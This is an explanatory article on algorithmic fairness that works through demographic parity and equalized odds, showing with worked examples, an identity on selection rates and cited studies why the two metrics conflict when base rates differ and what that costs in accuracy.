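# Training one classifier for both demographic parity and equalized odds: weighted penalties and their accuracy cost

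## The two fairness metrics and how a classifier is trained to meet them

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A bank may use one to predict which loan applicants will repay, and a court may use one to mark defendants as high or low risk. Developers train the classifier on past cases with known outcomes, and other people then use its output to decide whether to lend money or detain a defendant. Since the late 2000s, machine learning researchers have studied whether classifiers treat groups of people differently, and how to change them if they do. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age, often one that anti-discrimination law protects.

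Demographic parity and equalized odds are two of the most common fairness metrics. Demographic parity compares how often the classifier gives each group the positive label. Equalized odds compares the classifier's true positive and false positive rates across groups. A developer can train a single classifier using both metrics, but if the groups have different true shares of positive cases, the metrics conflict and accuracy usually falls.

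### Counting right and wrong decisions

All the quantities needed here come from each group's confusion table (or confusion matrix), which counts the group's members by true label and predicted label, giving four counts. "Positive" refers to the outcome that the model predicts, which may be welcome to the person, like a hire, or unwelcome, like a high risk rating.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B are truly positive. The classifier's only input is a yes/no signal, such as a test result. In both groups, the signal is positive for 80% of the truly positive people and 20% of the truly negative ones. The classifier predicts positive when the signal is positive and negative otherwise.

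| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (truly positive, labelled positive) | 400 | 240 |
| False negatives (truly positive, labelled negative) | 100 | 60 |
| False positives (truly negative, labelled positive) | 100 | 140 |
| True negatives (truly negative, labelled negative) | 400 | 560 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
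| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive. The selection rate is the share that the classifier labels positive, rightly or wrongly. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive (400 of 500 in group A, 240 of 300 in group B), and the false positive rate is the same share among truly negative people (100 of 500, and 140 of 700). Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly. These are linked:

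selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group B that gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a model treats a group. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a standard model to predict who earned more than $50,000 in US survey data from 1994. It was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Few people in those two groups earned that much, so a model that predicts almost none of them did is nearly always right. On a reconstruction of the same data, a different model correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners.

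### What each metric requires

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's label and G for the group. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The true label does not appear in the formula. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat an objection that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised: a firm could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and still pass as long as the percentages match. They proposed equalized odds, also called separation, which makes the same comparison separately among truly positive and truly negative people:

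P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires both groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The predicted label may still correlate with the group, but only through the true label. The two-group example meets equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. A classifier can easily satisfy it while treating unqualified people unequally. In *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) construct a hiring case in which the classifier accepts 94 of 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. Equal opportunity still holds because qualified men and qualified women are accepted at the same rate.

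Predictive parity requires that, among the people the classifier labels positive, the same share be truly positive in each group. It is easy to confuse with equalized odds because both involve true labels. In the two-group example, that share is 400 of 500 in group A, or 0.80, but 240 of 380 in group B, or 0.63, so predictive parity fails even though equalized odds holds.

This difference was behind a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely to have a high risk rating. That is a difference in false positive rates, which are half of equalized odds. Northpointe, the developer, answered with a check of predictive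 parity, which showed that among defendants with a high rating, about the same proportion were rearrested whatever their race.

Some standard references misstate what equalized odds implies. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, calls equalized odds stricter than demographic parity. Neither metric implies the other. The two-group example satisfies only equalized odds, and the firm that hires carelessly from one group satisfies only demographic parity. Makhlouf and colleagues state that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy in the two groups. Accuracy is equal in the example only because the classifier correctly classifies 80% of both the truly positive and the truly negative people. If the signal were instead positive for 90% of the truly positive and 40% of the truly negative people in both groups, equalized odds would still hold,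 but accuracy would be 0.75 in group A and 0.69 in group B.

### Measuring how far a classifier falls short

Real classifiers rarely meet either requirement exactly, so researchers measure a gap. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the groups' selection rates, which is 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12 in the example. With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest.

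Equalized odds involves two differences, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one number. Here, the equalized odds gap is the absolute difference in true positive rates plus the absolute difference in false positive rates. In the example it is 0. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two differences by default and their average as an option, while *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) keeps the two separate. The choice matters when comparing results. If true positive rates differ by 0.12 and false positive rates by 0.04, the gap is 0.16 using the sum, 0.12 using the larger difference and 0.08 using the average.

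A worse problem is that differences with opposite signs can cancel. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, has a function that averages the two differences without first taking absolute values. Suppose group A has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and group B has 0.80 and 0.20. The classifier is worse for group B on both rates, yet the differences are −0.10 and +0.10, so their average is zero. Fairlearn maintainers discussing a proposed code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, noticed this and chose to average absolute differences. AIF360 also has a function that does this, under a different name.

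*Equal Odds Difference*, documentation from the software vendor Fairo, gives a formula that adds the signed differences between groups in true positive rate and true negative rate. These differences cancel when one group's true positive and false positive rates are both higher by the same amount, for example because the classifier predicts positives more readily for that group. A reported gap of zero therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

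### Before, during or after training

To train a classifier, a developer chooses a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors on the labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Most classifiers compute a score for each person and label as positive everyone whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate and generally the false positive rate too.

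Researchers group fairness methods by whether they act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In learning fair representations, a method published by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013, the developer replaces people's original features with new ones that preserve as much information as possible while satisfying demographic parity. In-processing changes the training itself. The developer either adds a penalty to the loss that grows with a fairness gap or has the algorithm minimise the loss subject to a limit on the gap. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues, for instance, take a finished binary classifier and choose four probabilities of a positive final decision, one for each combination of group and predicted label. Finding the four values that meet equalized odds at the lowest expected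 loss is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve easily. Whoever applies the result must know each person's group when making the decision.

A mixture of two metrics with adjustable weights fits most naturally into in-processing, where the developer is already minimising a sum of terms, but in-processing is not the best choice for every purpose. Ding and colleagues trained a model to predict income across the whole United States. Without any intervention, it was 81.7% accurate and its selection rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. Post-processing for demographic parity cut that difference to 0.3 points and accuracy to 79.2%. Learning fair representations, a pre-processing method, cut the difference only to 16.6 points and accuracy to 78.7%, although other pre-processing methods may do better. Ding and colleagues conjecture that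 on their data no method for either metric will beat post-processing the best available model, because a well-tuned model is already close to the lowest achievable error.

### The usual test data

Most experiments in this field use a handful of public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles for *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. ACSIncome is a newer alternative.

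- Adult covers 48,842 people from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a score from the tool in 2013 or 2014, and the task is to predict a new jail booking within two years.
- German Credit covers people who borrowed from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether they paid every instalment on time.
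- ACSIncome covers about 1.66 million working people in the 2018 American Community Survey, and Ding and colleagues built it to replace Adult, with the same $50,000 threshold.

Fabris and colleagues consider it a merit of the three older datasets that base rates differ between groups, which is also why the two metrics conflict. They list many flaws in the datasets as well. COMPAS records rearrests rather than new offences, so its labels depend on where and whom the police choose to arrest. In German Credit, the same code covers men who are single and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it, yet many papers use this dataset to report fairness between the sexes. Adult's flaw is its income threshold of $50,000, which in 1994 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Ding and colleagues found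 that meeting either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000.

The loss of accuracy also varies by location. On ACSIncome, post-processing for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some US states and by nearly five in others. Any single figure for the accuracy lost therefore applies only to one dataset and one choice of threshold.

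### Why someone might want both

One reason is that outsiders can often see selection rates but not errors, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Under the four-fifths rule, long used in US employment law, a ratio of selection rates below 80% can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. The two-group example would fail this test, since 0.38 / 0.50 is 0.76, even though its equalized odds gap is zero. Fairlearn warns that the rule is not valid outside US employment law and does not settle a case even there.

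Federal support for such comparisons is also shrinking. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in 2026 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the agency's decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. The Federal Trade Commission pledged the same year to stop bringing cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

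The people being classified have more reason to care about errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that equalized odds is closer to their perspective, because a defendant who would not reoffend wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant.

People who think carefully about fairness metrics also disagree about which one to use. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), researchers explained several metrics to 18 lay participants using a credit rating scenario. Seven preferred conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in relevant respects such as savings and employment. One preferred equalized odds, one preferred equal opportunity, and none preferred demographic parity. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose different metrics for different attributes, and equalized odds received the most votes, five, for the foreign worker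 attribute. According to the same study, AI experts often choose demographic parity because it is easy to implement and common in compliance work. Both studies asked small groups about credit scenarios, so the vote counts are weak evidence, but they give a developer no reason to assume that one metric will satisfy everyone.

The other reason, a technical one, is that enforcing one metric gives a developer no control over the other. When Ding and colleagues used an in-processing method to enforce demographic parity on versions of the Adult task with income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000, the difference in true positive rates between the groups grew steadily as the threshold rose. In the two-group example, the equalized odds gap starts at zero, so closing the demographic parity gap must create a gap in the error rates unless the classifier ignores its signal entirely.

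## Why the two metrics conflict when base rates differ

In the two-group example, the classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, yet it selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. For any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, the gap in selection rates equals the difference between the groups' base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The gap therefore depends only on how much the base rates differ and how well the classifier separates positives from negatives.

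### An identity for the difference in selection rates

Write p_A and p_B for the groups' base rates, and TPR and FPR with the same subscripts for their true and false positive rates. Each group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Now imagine that group B kept its own true and false positive rates but had group A's base rate. Its selection rate would be p_A × TPR_B + (1 − p_A) × FPR_B. Group A differs from this imagined group only in its true and false positive rates, and the real group B differs from it only in its base rate. Adding the two differences gives

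selection rate of A − selection rate of B = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. Equalized odds requires TPR_A − TPR_B and FPR_A − FPR_B to be zero. Neither metric controls the base-rate term, the product at the end. Its second factor, TPR − FPR, measures how much more often the classifier gives a positive label to truly positive people than to truly negative people. This difference is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) call it the predictive signal in *The Pokémon Theorem* and derive the same identity for whole distributions of scores.

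In the two-group example, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so only the base-rate term remains. The base rates differ by 0.2, so the selection rates differ by (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.12.

Suppose a developer equalizes the selection rates by randomly picking 120 of the 620 people in group B whose signal is negative and labeling them positive. Both selection rates are now 0.50, but group B's true positive rate has risen to 0.839 and its false positive rate to 0.355. In the identity, the differences from group A in these two rates contribute 0.5 × (−0.039) + 0.5 × (−0.155) = −0.097, and the base-rate term contributes 0.2 × 0.484 = +0.097. The selection rates match only because unequal error rates offset the base-rate term.

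### What both metrics together require

Suppose that a classifier meets demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. Everything in the identity except the base-rate term is then zero, which leaves

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the classifier gives positive labels to truly positive and truly negative people at the same rate, so its label carries no information about the truth. It might label everyone positive, label nobody positive, or assign labels at random. The same argument applies to a score at every threshold, so a score whose whole distribution meets both metrics is also independent of the true label.

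Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the same result on a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. For a group with base rate p, all points with selection rate q lie on a downward line with slope 1 − 1/p that passes through (q, q). In the two-group example, the slope is −1 for group A and −2.33 for group B. Because the slopes differ, the lines cross only at (q, q), which is on the diagonal where a classifier does no better than random guessing. A classifier with the same error rates and the same selection rate for both groups must therefore be at that point, where its false positive rate equals its selection rate.

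Bargh and colleagues compare four classifiers for an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants predicted to repay. Among 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid on time, a base rate of 0.33. Among 2,000 young workers, 200 did, a base rate of 0.10. Each table cell gives the rate for experienced workers, then the rate for young workers.

| Requirements met exactly | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
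|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Demographic parity and equal true positive rates | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Demographic parity and equal false positive rates | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

The classifier that meets both metrics does no better than approving 30% of applicants at random. It rejects 1,540 of the 2,200 people who would have repaid.

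Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, are mainly concerned with audits. Auditors without true labels compare selection rates, a check that Dutch anti-discrimination guidance recommends. But selection rates can be equal when error rates differ, as in the last two rows of the table, and can differ when error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore urge auditors to look into base rates before interpreting a gap. The identity shows that, under exact equalized odds, the demographic parity gap is the base-rate difference times a signal of at most 1. A gap larger than the base-rate difference therefore proves that the error rates differ, while a smaller gap is consistent with either equal or unequal error rates.

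### Which assumptions the proof needs

The two metrics conflict only when base rates differ. If the base rates are equal, equalized odds implies demographic parity, because groups with the same base rate and the same true and false positive rates have the same selection rate. Demographic parity still doesn't imply equalized odds, since a classifier could classify one group accurately and select at random from the other at the same rate. Under equalized odds, the demographic parity gap is proportional to the difference in base rates, for a given difference between the true and false positive rates. These base rates are calculated from the recorded labels, so biased recording can create or enlarge the conflict.

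The proof also requires a classifier that is better than guessing, but making the classifier more accurate does not resolve the conflict. A perfect classifier has a signal of 1 and meets equalized odds, but its demographic parity gap equals the full base-rate difference. In the two-group example, that gap would be 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the imperfect classifier.

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds differs from the better-known one behind the COMPAS dispute, which is between equal error rates and calibration. A score is calibrated if, in each group, the share of people with a given score who are truly positive equals that score. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can be calibrated and also give both groups the same average score among truly positive people and the same average score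 among truly negative people. Perfect prediction therefore resolves the COMPAS conflict, but it worsens the one between demographic parity and equalized odds. Mitchell and colleagues note that the incompatibilities involving demographic parity have played a smaller part in public debate.

When the label has three possible values instead of two, an informative classifier can satisfy both metrics exactly even if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose an exam has three results (poor, average and good) and a classifier selects 20%, 50% and 80% of the people with each result, whatever their group. In one group, 30% of people do poorly, 40% are average and 30% do well. In the other, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. The classifier satisfies demographic parity because it selects half of each group, and equalized odds because people with the same result are selected at the same rate in both groups.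 It is informative because people with better results are selected more often.

This exception is narrow, though. Both metrics can be satisfied here because one group has more people at both extremes, and these balance out. If one group is more likely than the other to be at least average, and also more likely to be good, no classifier that favours better results can satisfy both. The exception doesn't extend to more than two groups, because the identity holds for each pair, and one pair with different base rates is enough to cause the conflict.

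### Which weaker combinations survive

Equalized odds is two requirements, and demographic parity is compatible with either one alone. Set the selection rates and the true positive rates equal in the identity, and the false positive rates must satisfy

FPR_B − FPR_A = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B) / (1 − p_A)

A classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity in the two-group example. The developer can leave group A's predictions unchanged and, in group B, keep the 240 true positives while raising false positives from 140 to 260. Both groups then have a selection rate of 0.50 and a true positive rate of 0.80, but the false positive rate is 0.20 in group A and 0.37 in group B. A signal that is right 80% of the time is accurate enough to achieve this. The developer gives a positive label to about 94% of the people in group B with a positive signal and 23% of those with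 a negative one, choosing at random within each set.

The group with the lower base rate always has the higher false positive rate, provided the classifier does better than guessing. If a positive label means a loan, more of that group's members get loans they cannot repay. If it means a high risk rating, more of the group's harmless members get flagged, the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to in COMPAS.

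The alternative is to equalise the false positive rates and let the true positive rates differ. The formula is the same except that the divisor is p_A instead of 1 − p_A. When fewer than half of group A are truly positive, p_A is the smaller divisor, so the same base-rate term produces a larger difference in true positive rates than it would in false positive rates. For the experienced workers in the mortgage case, whose base rate is one third, the difference would be twice as large.

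Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, asked which sets of common requirements a binary classifier can meet together. They considered seven:

- equal selection rates
- equal true positive rates
- equal false positive rates
- predictive parity
- equal shares of truly positive people among those labelled negative
- equal accuracy
- equal ratios of false negatives to false positives

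They call a set of requirements maximal if all of them can hold at once but adding any other requirement from the list makes that impossible. There are twelve maximal sets, seven with two requirements and five with three.

Their test of what is possible is easy to pass, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Defrance and De Bie (2023) count a set of metrics as possible if, for some range of different base rates, the entries of both groups' confusion tables can still vary over some range. All 21 pairs pass, including demographic parity with equal opportunity. Five of the 35 sets of three pass, including demographic parity with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the remaining equations for that set make each group's true positive rate equal to its false positive rate. A classifier that meets this condition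 is only guessing, and the entries can vary because it can guess "positive" with any probability.

Another of the five, equalized odds with equal accuracy, is a useful combination. It is possible if the classifier is right equally often about truly positive and truly negative people, as in the two-group example, where it is right 80% of the time for both. Demographic parity belongs to no other possible set of three. So when base rates differ, a classifier that beats guessing can combine demographic parity with any one of the other six requirements. Some classifiers also meet a second one, but only in special cases that the test excludes. For instance, equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal accuracy hold together only if the true positive rate is exactly 0.5. A given model may be unable to meet even a pair that passes, because the test covers only the arithmetic of the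 tables, not how well the available data predict the label.

### How much signal small violations allow

Exact equality is rare in practice, and nobody needs it. What a developer needs to know is how much signal a classifier can keep if both gaps are small. Matsui Smola and Smola answer this by taking absolute values in the identity. Let ε be the demographic parity gap and ρ the larger of the differences in true positive rates and in false positive rates. The identity weights those two differences by p_A and 1 − p_A, which add up to 1, so together they contribute at most ρ. Therefore, in each group,

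TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

The equalized odds gap used here is the sum of the two differences. It is therefore never smaller than ρ, so the bound also holds when this gap replaces ρ.

In the two-group example, the original classifier has ε = 0.12 and ρ = 0, so the bound is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the classifier's signal. If a developer allowed only 0.02 for each violation, the signal could be at most 0.2, a third of the original.

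The example is on the bound, as is any classifier that meets equalized odds exactly, because the identity then contains only the base-rate term. A developer can move along the bound by applying the classifier to a random share of people and giving everyone else the same fixed label. If half the people in each group get an automatic negative, the true positive rate falls to 0.4 and the false positive rate to 0.1. The selection rates become 0.25 and 0.19. The signal and the demographic parity gap have both halved, and the equalized odds gap is still zero, so no one can improve the bound in this range. But the method is unattractive for a bank or a court because it reduces the demographic parity gap by discarding the classifier's predictions for half the people.

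A classifier can have more signal than exact equalized odds permits, but the best trade-off then depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola compute that trade-off with a linear program in three steps.

1. Estimate each person's probability of being truly positive, using a model that was not trained on that person.
2. In each group, let the classifier draw its threshold at random from a list of candidates. The group's selection, true positive and false positive rates are then weighted averages of the rates at each threshold, so they are linear in the probabilities of drawing each one.
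3. Choose those probabilities to maximise TPR − FPR while keeping ε + ρ within a budget, and repeat for different budgets.

Hardt and colleagues use the same kind of classifier, with a random threshold for each group, to minimise error under equalized odds.

Matsui Smola and Smola ran the program on Adult, COMPAS and the California subset of ACSIncome, with ten random splits of each dataset into training, validation and test data. The table gives the strongest signal they found under exact equalized odds and the demographic parity gap that the identity implies.

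| | Adult | COMPAS | ACSIncome, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | men and women | Black and white defendants | white and non-white people |
| Difference in base rates | 0.199 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Strongest signal under equalized odds | 0.633 | 0.306 | 0.636 |
| Implied demographic parity gap | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.055 |
| Violations on test data, relative to the bound | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.005 |

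The conflict is therefore much milder on some datasets than on others. If each violation can be as large as 0.02, the signal can be at most 0.20 on Adult, less than a third of what equalized odds alone permits. The limit is 0.47 on ACSIncome and 0.30 on COMPAS, where it is almost all the signal available. The conflict is mild on COMPAS mainly because the data predict rearrest poorly, so there is little signal to produce a gap.

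In all 30 combinations of dataset and split, the strongest signal under equalized odds equaled the best signal that thresholds could achieve in the harder-to-predict group alone. Equalized odds did not reduce that group's signal, but it lowered the other group's signal to the same level. On Adult, the easier-to-predict group could have reached a signal of 0.730 without the constraint.

The bound is algebra and holds on any set of people, so the fact that no classifier broke it is not evidence for it. The tests are useful for checking whether a classifier on the bound in the training data stays close to it on new data, where the error rates no longer match exactly. The last row of the table shows that it did on ACSIncome and nearly did on Adult. The COMPAS test was too weak to tell, because it would have passed a classifier with about 2.4 times the violations that the bound requires.

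They also compared standard methods with the program. Exponentiated gradient, an in-processing method that trains a classifier within a set tolerance, came close at tolerances of up to 0.02. For the same signal on test data, its violations were 0.95 to 1.08 times the program's on Adult and 1.04 to 1.89 times on ACSIncome. Three methods that learn fair features, including Learning Fair Representations, mostly fell well short of the bound. None could have fully succeeded, because features that meet both metrics exactly carry no information about the label when base rates differ.

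The paper's title refers to a broader theorem, which holds even when base rates are equal. The theorem treats a fairness criterion as a comparison of the groups' averages on some function of people's features. If the groups' features differ in any way, a classifier will always fail some comparison, however many others it passes. By the paper's measure, accounting for 90% of the difference took at least 12 comparisons on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on ACSIncome. Passing both metrics would therefore not certify a classifier as fair, but the theorem does not show that the failed comparison matters to anyone. On Adult, the function that best separates men from women mostly tracks hours worked. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that developers should decide which violations to accept based on the setting, and suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates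 in hiring.

They also turn the identity into a limit on accuracy. If a classifier meets equalized odds exactly and p is the base rate of the whole population, its error rate is at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − demographic parity gap / |p_A − p_B|)

With no demographic parity gap, the lower limit on the error rate equals the error rate of giving everyone the more common label, which is 0.40 in the two-group example. With a gap of 0.12, the limit falls to 0.16, and the classifier's actual error rate is 0.20.

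### When both gaps can shrink together

The bound restricts how small the two gaps can be together, but most trained classifiers start well away from it. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, tested whether reducing one violation also reduces the other. They measured violations with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero only if the two are independent. With R for the prediction, G for the group and Y for the true label, they show that

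I(R; G | Y) = I(R; G) − I(R; Y) + I(R; Y | G)

The left side is the violation of equalized odds, and I(R; G) is the violation of demographic parity. The other two terms measure how much the prediction reveals about the true label, overall and within groups. If those terms stay fixed, reducing the demographic parity violation reduces the equalized odds violation by the same amount. They rarely stay fixed, so the formula suggests, but does not guarantee, that reducing one violation will reduce the other.

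Hertweck and Räz then trained logistic regression models on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, adding either the demographic parity violation or the equalized odds violation to the loss as a penalty with a weight between 0 and 100. Penalising either violation also reduced the other. On Adult, though, the equalized odds penalty reduced the equalized odds violation only at low weights. Both penalties reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

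The loss of accuracy could mean that the penalty shrank both gaps by pushing the classifier towards guessing, where both gaps are zero. The experiment does not distinguish this from a real improvement.

The identity shows how far a classifier can improve on both metrics before they conflict. A different classifier for the same two groups might have true and false positive rates of 0.85 and 0.25 in group A and 0.70 and 0.15 in group B. Its demographic parity gap is 0.235, of which 0.125 comes from the unequal true and false positive rates and 0.11 from the base-rate term. Lowering group A's rates to match group B's removes the equalized odds gap and more than half of the demographic parity gap, and it reduces signal by only 0.05 in group A and not at all in group B. After that, a developer has to choose between the metrics, because the remaining 0.11 can shrink only if the classifier gives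 up signal or the error rates move apart again, this time in the opposite direction.

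## How much accuracy each requirement costs in theory

When training for both demographic parity and equalized odds lowers accuracy, part of the loss may be unavoidable and part may come from a poor training method. To separate the two, researchers calculate the highest accuracy any method could achieve with the same data, with and without the fairness constraints. In the two-group example, the highest accuracy is 0.80 without constraints, 0.80 with equalized odds, 0.764 with demographic parity, and 0.60 with both.

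### Thresholds that shift by group

Suppose a developer knew each person's probability η of being truly positive, given their features and group. The most accurate classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, would label everyone with η above 1/2 positive, because that is the more likely outcome for them. Changing one person's label from the one this classifier assigns reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2η − 1|, which is 0 at η = 0.5 and 0.6 at η = 0.8.

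The two-group example contains only four kinds of people:

| | People | η | Correct decisions lost per changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive signal | 500 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Group A, negative signal | 500 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Group B, positive signal | 380 | 0.632 | 0.263 |
| Group B, negative signal | 620 | 0.097 | 0.806 |

The best classifier follows the signal in both groups and classifies 1,600 of the 2,000 people correctly. It selects 500 people in group A and 380 in group B, so demographic parity requires changing 120 labels. Selecting 120 more people in group B, as in the earlier illustration, loses 120 × 0.806 = 96.8 correct decisions. Selecting 120 fewer in group A loses only 120 × 0.6 = 72, which leaves 1,528 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.764. Changing the labels of people in group B with a positive signal would lose the fewest correct decisions per label, but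 it would widen the gap.

The general rule behind this calculation goes back to Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*. They showed that the most accurate classifier under approximate demographic parity still compares η with a threshold, and that the constraint adds a correction to the threshold. For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies η instead. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, then gave explicit thresholds for any tolerance. Let A be the group with the higher selection rate, and let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the population. The classifier labels a person positive if

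group A: η > 1/2 + t / (2w_A)

group B: η > 1/2 − t / (2w_B)

Here t is the smallest nonnegative number that brings the demographic parity gap within the tolerance. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test for a fixed rate of false alarms. Each positive label adds a known amount to expected accuracy and a known amount to the gap, so the best classifier gives a positive label only where the gain in accuracy exceeds t times the increase in the gap. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each changed label has a larger effect on that group's selection rate.

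The number t is also the rate at which accuracy falls as the tolerance shrinks. In the example both shares are 1/2, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. No labels change until t reaches 0.3, when group A's threshold reaches 0.80, the value of η for its people with a positive signal. Group B's threshold of 0.20 lies between its two values of η and changes no labels. Each 0.01 reduction in the demographic parity gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

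All 500 people on group A's threshold have the same η, so the classifier has to pick 380 of them at random. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that for a broad class of constraints, the best classifier still uses a threshold for each group and may choose at random among people exactly on it.

Equalized odds needs two prices, t₁ for the difference in true positive rates and t₂ for the difference in false positive rates. Write π_A for the share of the whole population that is in group A and truly positive, and ν_A for the share that is in group A and truly negative. In group A, the rule that Zeng and colleagues derive amounts to labelling a person positive if

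η × (1 − t₁/π_A) > (1 − η) × (1 + t₂/ν_A)

In group B, the signs before t₁ and t₂ are reversed and the shares are those of group B. The left side is the adjusted value of a true positive, weighted by its probability, and the right side is the adjusted loss from a false positive. Both t₁ and t₂ can be negative, and when both are zero, the rule reduces to η > 1/2. Demographic parity applies the same adjustment to every positive prediction in a group, whereas the adjustment for equalized odds depends on the true label.

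One threshold per group is not always enough for equalized odds. A threshold on η achieves the highest true positive rate that the group's data permit at its false positive rate. If one group is easier to predict, exact equalized odds may require a lower true positive rate in that group at the same false positive rate, as Matsui Smola and Smola found on Adult. The best classifier must then choose at random between thresholds for that group, as in Hardt and colleagues' method.

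All of this assumes that the classifier may use group membership in its decisions. If it may not, Menon and Williamson's correction depends on the probability that each person belongs to each group, given the other features. This restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. In the two-group example, a classifier that uses only the signal always meets equalized odds, because the signal has the same error rates in both groups. It can meet demographic parity only by ignoring the signal, so demographic parity alone lowers the best accuracy to 0.60.

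### Optimising over one table of counts

Thresholds are awkward to work with when several constraints apply at once. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) instead treats the entries of the two groups' confusion tables as the unknowns. The name stands for fairness-confusion tensor, which is the two tables stacked together. The method has three steps.

1. Fix what the data determine. In the example, group A's true positives and false negatives must add up to 500, and its false positives and true negatives must too. With the same conditions for group B, only four of the eight counts are free.
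2. Write each fairness metric as an equation in the counts. Equal true positive rates, for instance, means that group A's true positives divided by 500 equal group B's divided by 300. Demographic parity and equalized odds both give linear equations, while predictive parity involves products of counts.
3. Find the counts with the fewest errors that satisfy the equations, or that come within a chosen tolerance.

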